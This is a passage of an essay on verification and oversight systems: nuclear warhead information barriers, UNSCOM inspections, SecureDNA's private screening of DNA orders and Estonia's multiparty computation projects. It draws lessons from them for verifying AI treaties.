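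These methods count warheads, but under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that each object to be dismantled was a real one. Detailed radiation measurements could confirm this, but they would also reveal secrets of the design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed box that measures the radiation, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light.

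The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and American scientists demonstrated one to Russian experts in 2000. Britain and Norway later built one together. No treaty has used one. A major obstacle is that the host fears the device hides a transmitter, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged its green light. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical devices, so the inspector can pick one to use and others to take apart.

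In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check a warhead without measuring its secret design. Suppose a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one spot on a detector. The host secretly loads that spot with a count of 700 beforehand, so the final reading is 1,000. The host loads every other spot so that its total is also 1,000, and the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through to the first spot gives a reading of 1,100 there.

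The host could cheat by loading 600 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a second warhead known to be real, perhaps one picked at random from a missile on duty. The host prepares two detectors, and the inspector decides which detector goes with which object. A host who has prepared one detector for the fake will be caught half the time, and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting through ten rounds undetected. A team tested the idea in 2016, using metal cubes instead of warheads.

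Iraq shows how both narrow and broad inspections can fail. In the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order, but their checks didn't establish whether Iraq had declared everything. Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb at the time.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave a new body, UNSCOM, much wider access in Iraq. Its inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and helped to expose a biological weapons programme. But in 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and had stopped cooperating in 1998. UN weapons inspectors did not return until late 2002. The misuse gave Iraq a good argument against inspections, although Iraq also had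 its own reasons for wanting them to end.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. But biotechnology firms want to keep their designs secret, and a list of the most dangerous sequences could help someone make a weapon. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) presents SecureDNA, a free system that protects both the designs and the list.

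Like the search for the bank robber, SecureDNA relies on the fact that the order of encryption steps doesn't matter. Several servers share a secret key, which SecureDNA has already used to scramble the list of dangerous sequences. The DNA company's software breaks an order into short pieces and disguises each one before sending it to the servers. The servers scramble each piece without seeing what it is, and the company's software then removes the disguise.

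As a small example, suppose the piece of DNA is the number 4, the servers' secret power is 5, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The company disguises 4 by raising it to the power 3, which gives 18. The servers raise 18 to the power 5, which gives 3. The company removes its disguise by raising 3 to the power 4, which gives 12, the same result as raising the original 4 to the power 5. If 12 is on the scrambled list, the order contains something dangerous. This check doesn't reveal the 4 to the servers or the secret power to the company.

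The DNA company has to see the order to make the DNA, so the system protects the customer's privacy only from the people who run the screening. Customers also can't read the list. But SecureDNA has published its source code, and outside researchers have examined it in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025).

SecureDNA has moved beyond laboratory demonstration. Baum and colleagues ran it on 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It is also one of three partners in monthly tests that NIST began in August 2025, in which DNA companies sort dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

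The larger gap is in who has to screen. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued its first policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the policy covers only sequences of at least 50 letters, whereas SecureDNA can screen pieces as short as 30. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's creators, warns that someone could buy shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap.

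Coverage is worse abroad. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* cites data showing that only a small fraction of the world's more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. A private check exists and works, but a buyer can often go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

### One tax office, two decisions

Estonia is often cited as an example of privacy-preserving analysis in government. Garfinkel said in his 2018 talk that he believed the Estonian government had used such a method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' records, but the published account of the project contradicts this.

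In 2013 Estonia was losing over €220 million a year because companies avoided value-added tax. The government wanted a law requiring companies to report their invoices, so that the tax office could look for mismatches. If company A reports sales of €10,000 to company B, but B reports purchases of €20,000 from A, one of them is probably cheating. The president vetoed the law, partly because it would create a database of almost all of Estonia's business secrets.

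Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, describe a prototype that used secure multiparty computation to look for tax fraud in companies' invoices. The tax office, a traders' association and a state registry centre would each hold one piece of every number. They would compare the invoices together, and the tax office would learn only which companies looked risky. It could then ask for those companies' records.

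In tests on artificial data, the prototype was fast enough to process a month of Estonian invoices in an estimated ten days, using about €20,000 of hardware. The tax office's existing process took three days. The office's staff accepted that the prototype protected secrets better than existing technology, but its analysts objected that they would have to show their fraud-detection methods to the other two organisations. Those organisations could also have blocked searches they hadn't agreed to.

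The president then accepted a revised law that still let the tax office collect the invoices, and the office built an ordinary, unencrypted system. *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*, by Cybernetica, the company that developed the prototype, describes a later test on cloud computers but no use by the tax office.

The same office did take part in a private computation in 2015. Estonian universities suspected that students were failing to finish their degrees because they had jobs. Testing this required linking tax and education records, but tax secrecy rules prevented the office from handing over individual records. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) explains how three organisations jointly analysed more than ten million tax records and 600,000 education records without any of them seeing the data. The usual alternative, which leaves out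 people in very small groups, would have lost 10% to 30% of the sample.

The technology was similar in both projects, so it can't explain the different decisions. In the student study, the law blocked the simpler method. In the fraud case, the tax office could get a law giving it all the invoices, and private computation would only have limited what it could do with them.

### Who could refuse

| System | Was it used? | Who held the keys or ran the check | What it could reveal | Could those watched check it? | Could they stop it? |
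|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Barely | Two US agencies | Whole calls | No, the cipher was secret | Yes, by not buying it |
| Greek wiretap function | Yes, by intruders | Vodafone, then the intruders | Whole calls | No | No |
| US wiretap systems | Yes, and hackers got in | Phone companies | Whole calls and records | No | No |
| Apple's photo scanning | No | Apple | Known abuse images | Partly, because the list was secret | Yes, by not using iCloud Photos |
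| UNSCOM in Iraq | Yes | UN inspectors | Almost anything about banned weapons | Poorly | Only by defying the UN |
| New START inspections | Yes | Both countries | Numbers of warheads | Yes | Yes |
| Information barriers | Only in trials | Both countries | A green or red light | Yes | Yes |
| SecureDNA | Yes, to an unclear extent | Several servers | Matches with a list | Partly, because the list is secret | Suppliers can, unless a rule requires screening |
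| Estonian fraud search | Only a prototype | Three organisations | Risky companies | Yes, through the traders' association | Yes, in the same way |
| Estonian student study | Once | Three organisations | Statistics | Students couldn't, but the data's owners could | Students couldn't, but the data's owners could |

The systems that intruders took over could copy whole conversations, and their owners kept them ready on networks that served millions of people. Intruders can steal less from a narrow system. For example, someone who broke into one of SecureDNA's servers would find disguised pieces of DNA sequences and only part of a key.

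Which systems governments accepted depended on whether they could get the raw data, as well as on how narrow the systems were. Nuclear powers designed narrow inspections because neither side would show the other its warheads, and Estonian officials used private computation when the law left them no easier way. When an authority could get the raw data, as with the Estonian invoices, it took them. This suggests that the private checks in AI treaty designs are more likely to be accepted between rival states than between a government and the companies or citizens it can compel.

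Oversight is also fragile when those subject to it can refuse. Customers ignored Clipper, and Russia stopped the New START inspections when relations with the United States collapsed. Blaze's advice to keep wiretap functions off until someone needs them is a useful compromise, because it gives intruders fewer active functions to exploit without letting suspects block a court order.

These cases provide little evidence on one of the main fears about entrenchment, that governments will gradually extend a narrow check to new targets. Clipper and Apple's system provoked the fiercest arguments about this, but neither had enough users to show whether it would happen. UNSCOM is the clearest example of overseers using their access for another purpose, but its access was broad from the start, so it doesn't show a narrow check being extended.

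### Why AI may turn out differently

Ten cases are too few to establish general rules, and they are not a random sample. Engineers and journalists remember the Athens affair because it was spectacular, but wiretap systems that work properly for 20 years rarely get written about. American courts authorise thousands of wiretaps a year, and most probably cause no such scandal.

The known cases can also make these systems look safer than they are. Vodafone discovered its intruders only because they accidentally disrupted text messages, so more careful intruders may have gone unnoticed elsewhere. The information barriers and the Estonian fraud search have clean records partly because nobody has relied on them, and they haven't had to withstand a government that badly wanted to cheat.

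The successful checks also looked for things that were unusually easy to verify. Warheads give off radiation, a dangerous virus has a known sequence, and two invoices either match or don't. A regulator can check an AI model's hash in the same way, but no list can show whether a user is planning an attack. Warheads are also much harder to copy than models. If inspectors count ten warheads and watch a country dismantle one, nine remain, but deleting one copy of a model achieves nothing if the developer has hidden another.

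The intruders in the Greek case needed about 6,500 lines of code in a programming style that few people outside Ericsson and its Athens contractor had mastered. AI can now write much of such code for people without that expertise, so a central wiretap function is probably more dangerous to build than it was in 2004. AI could also help defenders. A phone company could have software compare its active taps with its court orders every night, but this would work only if the software ran on a separate machine that the intruders didn't control.
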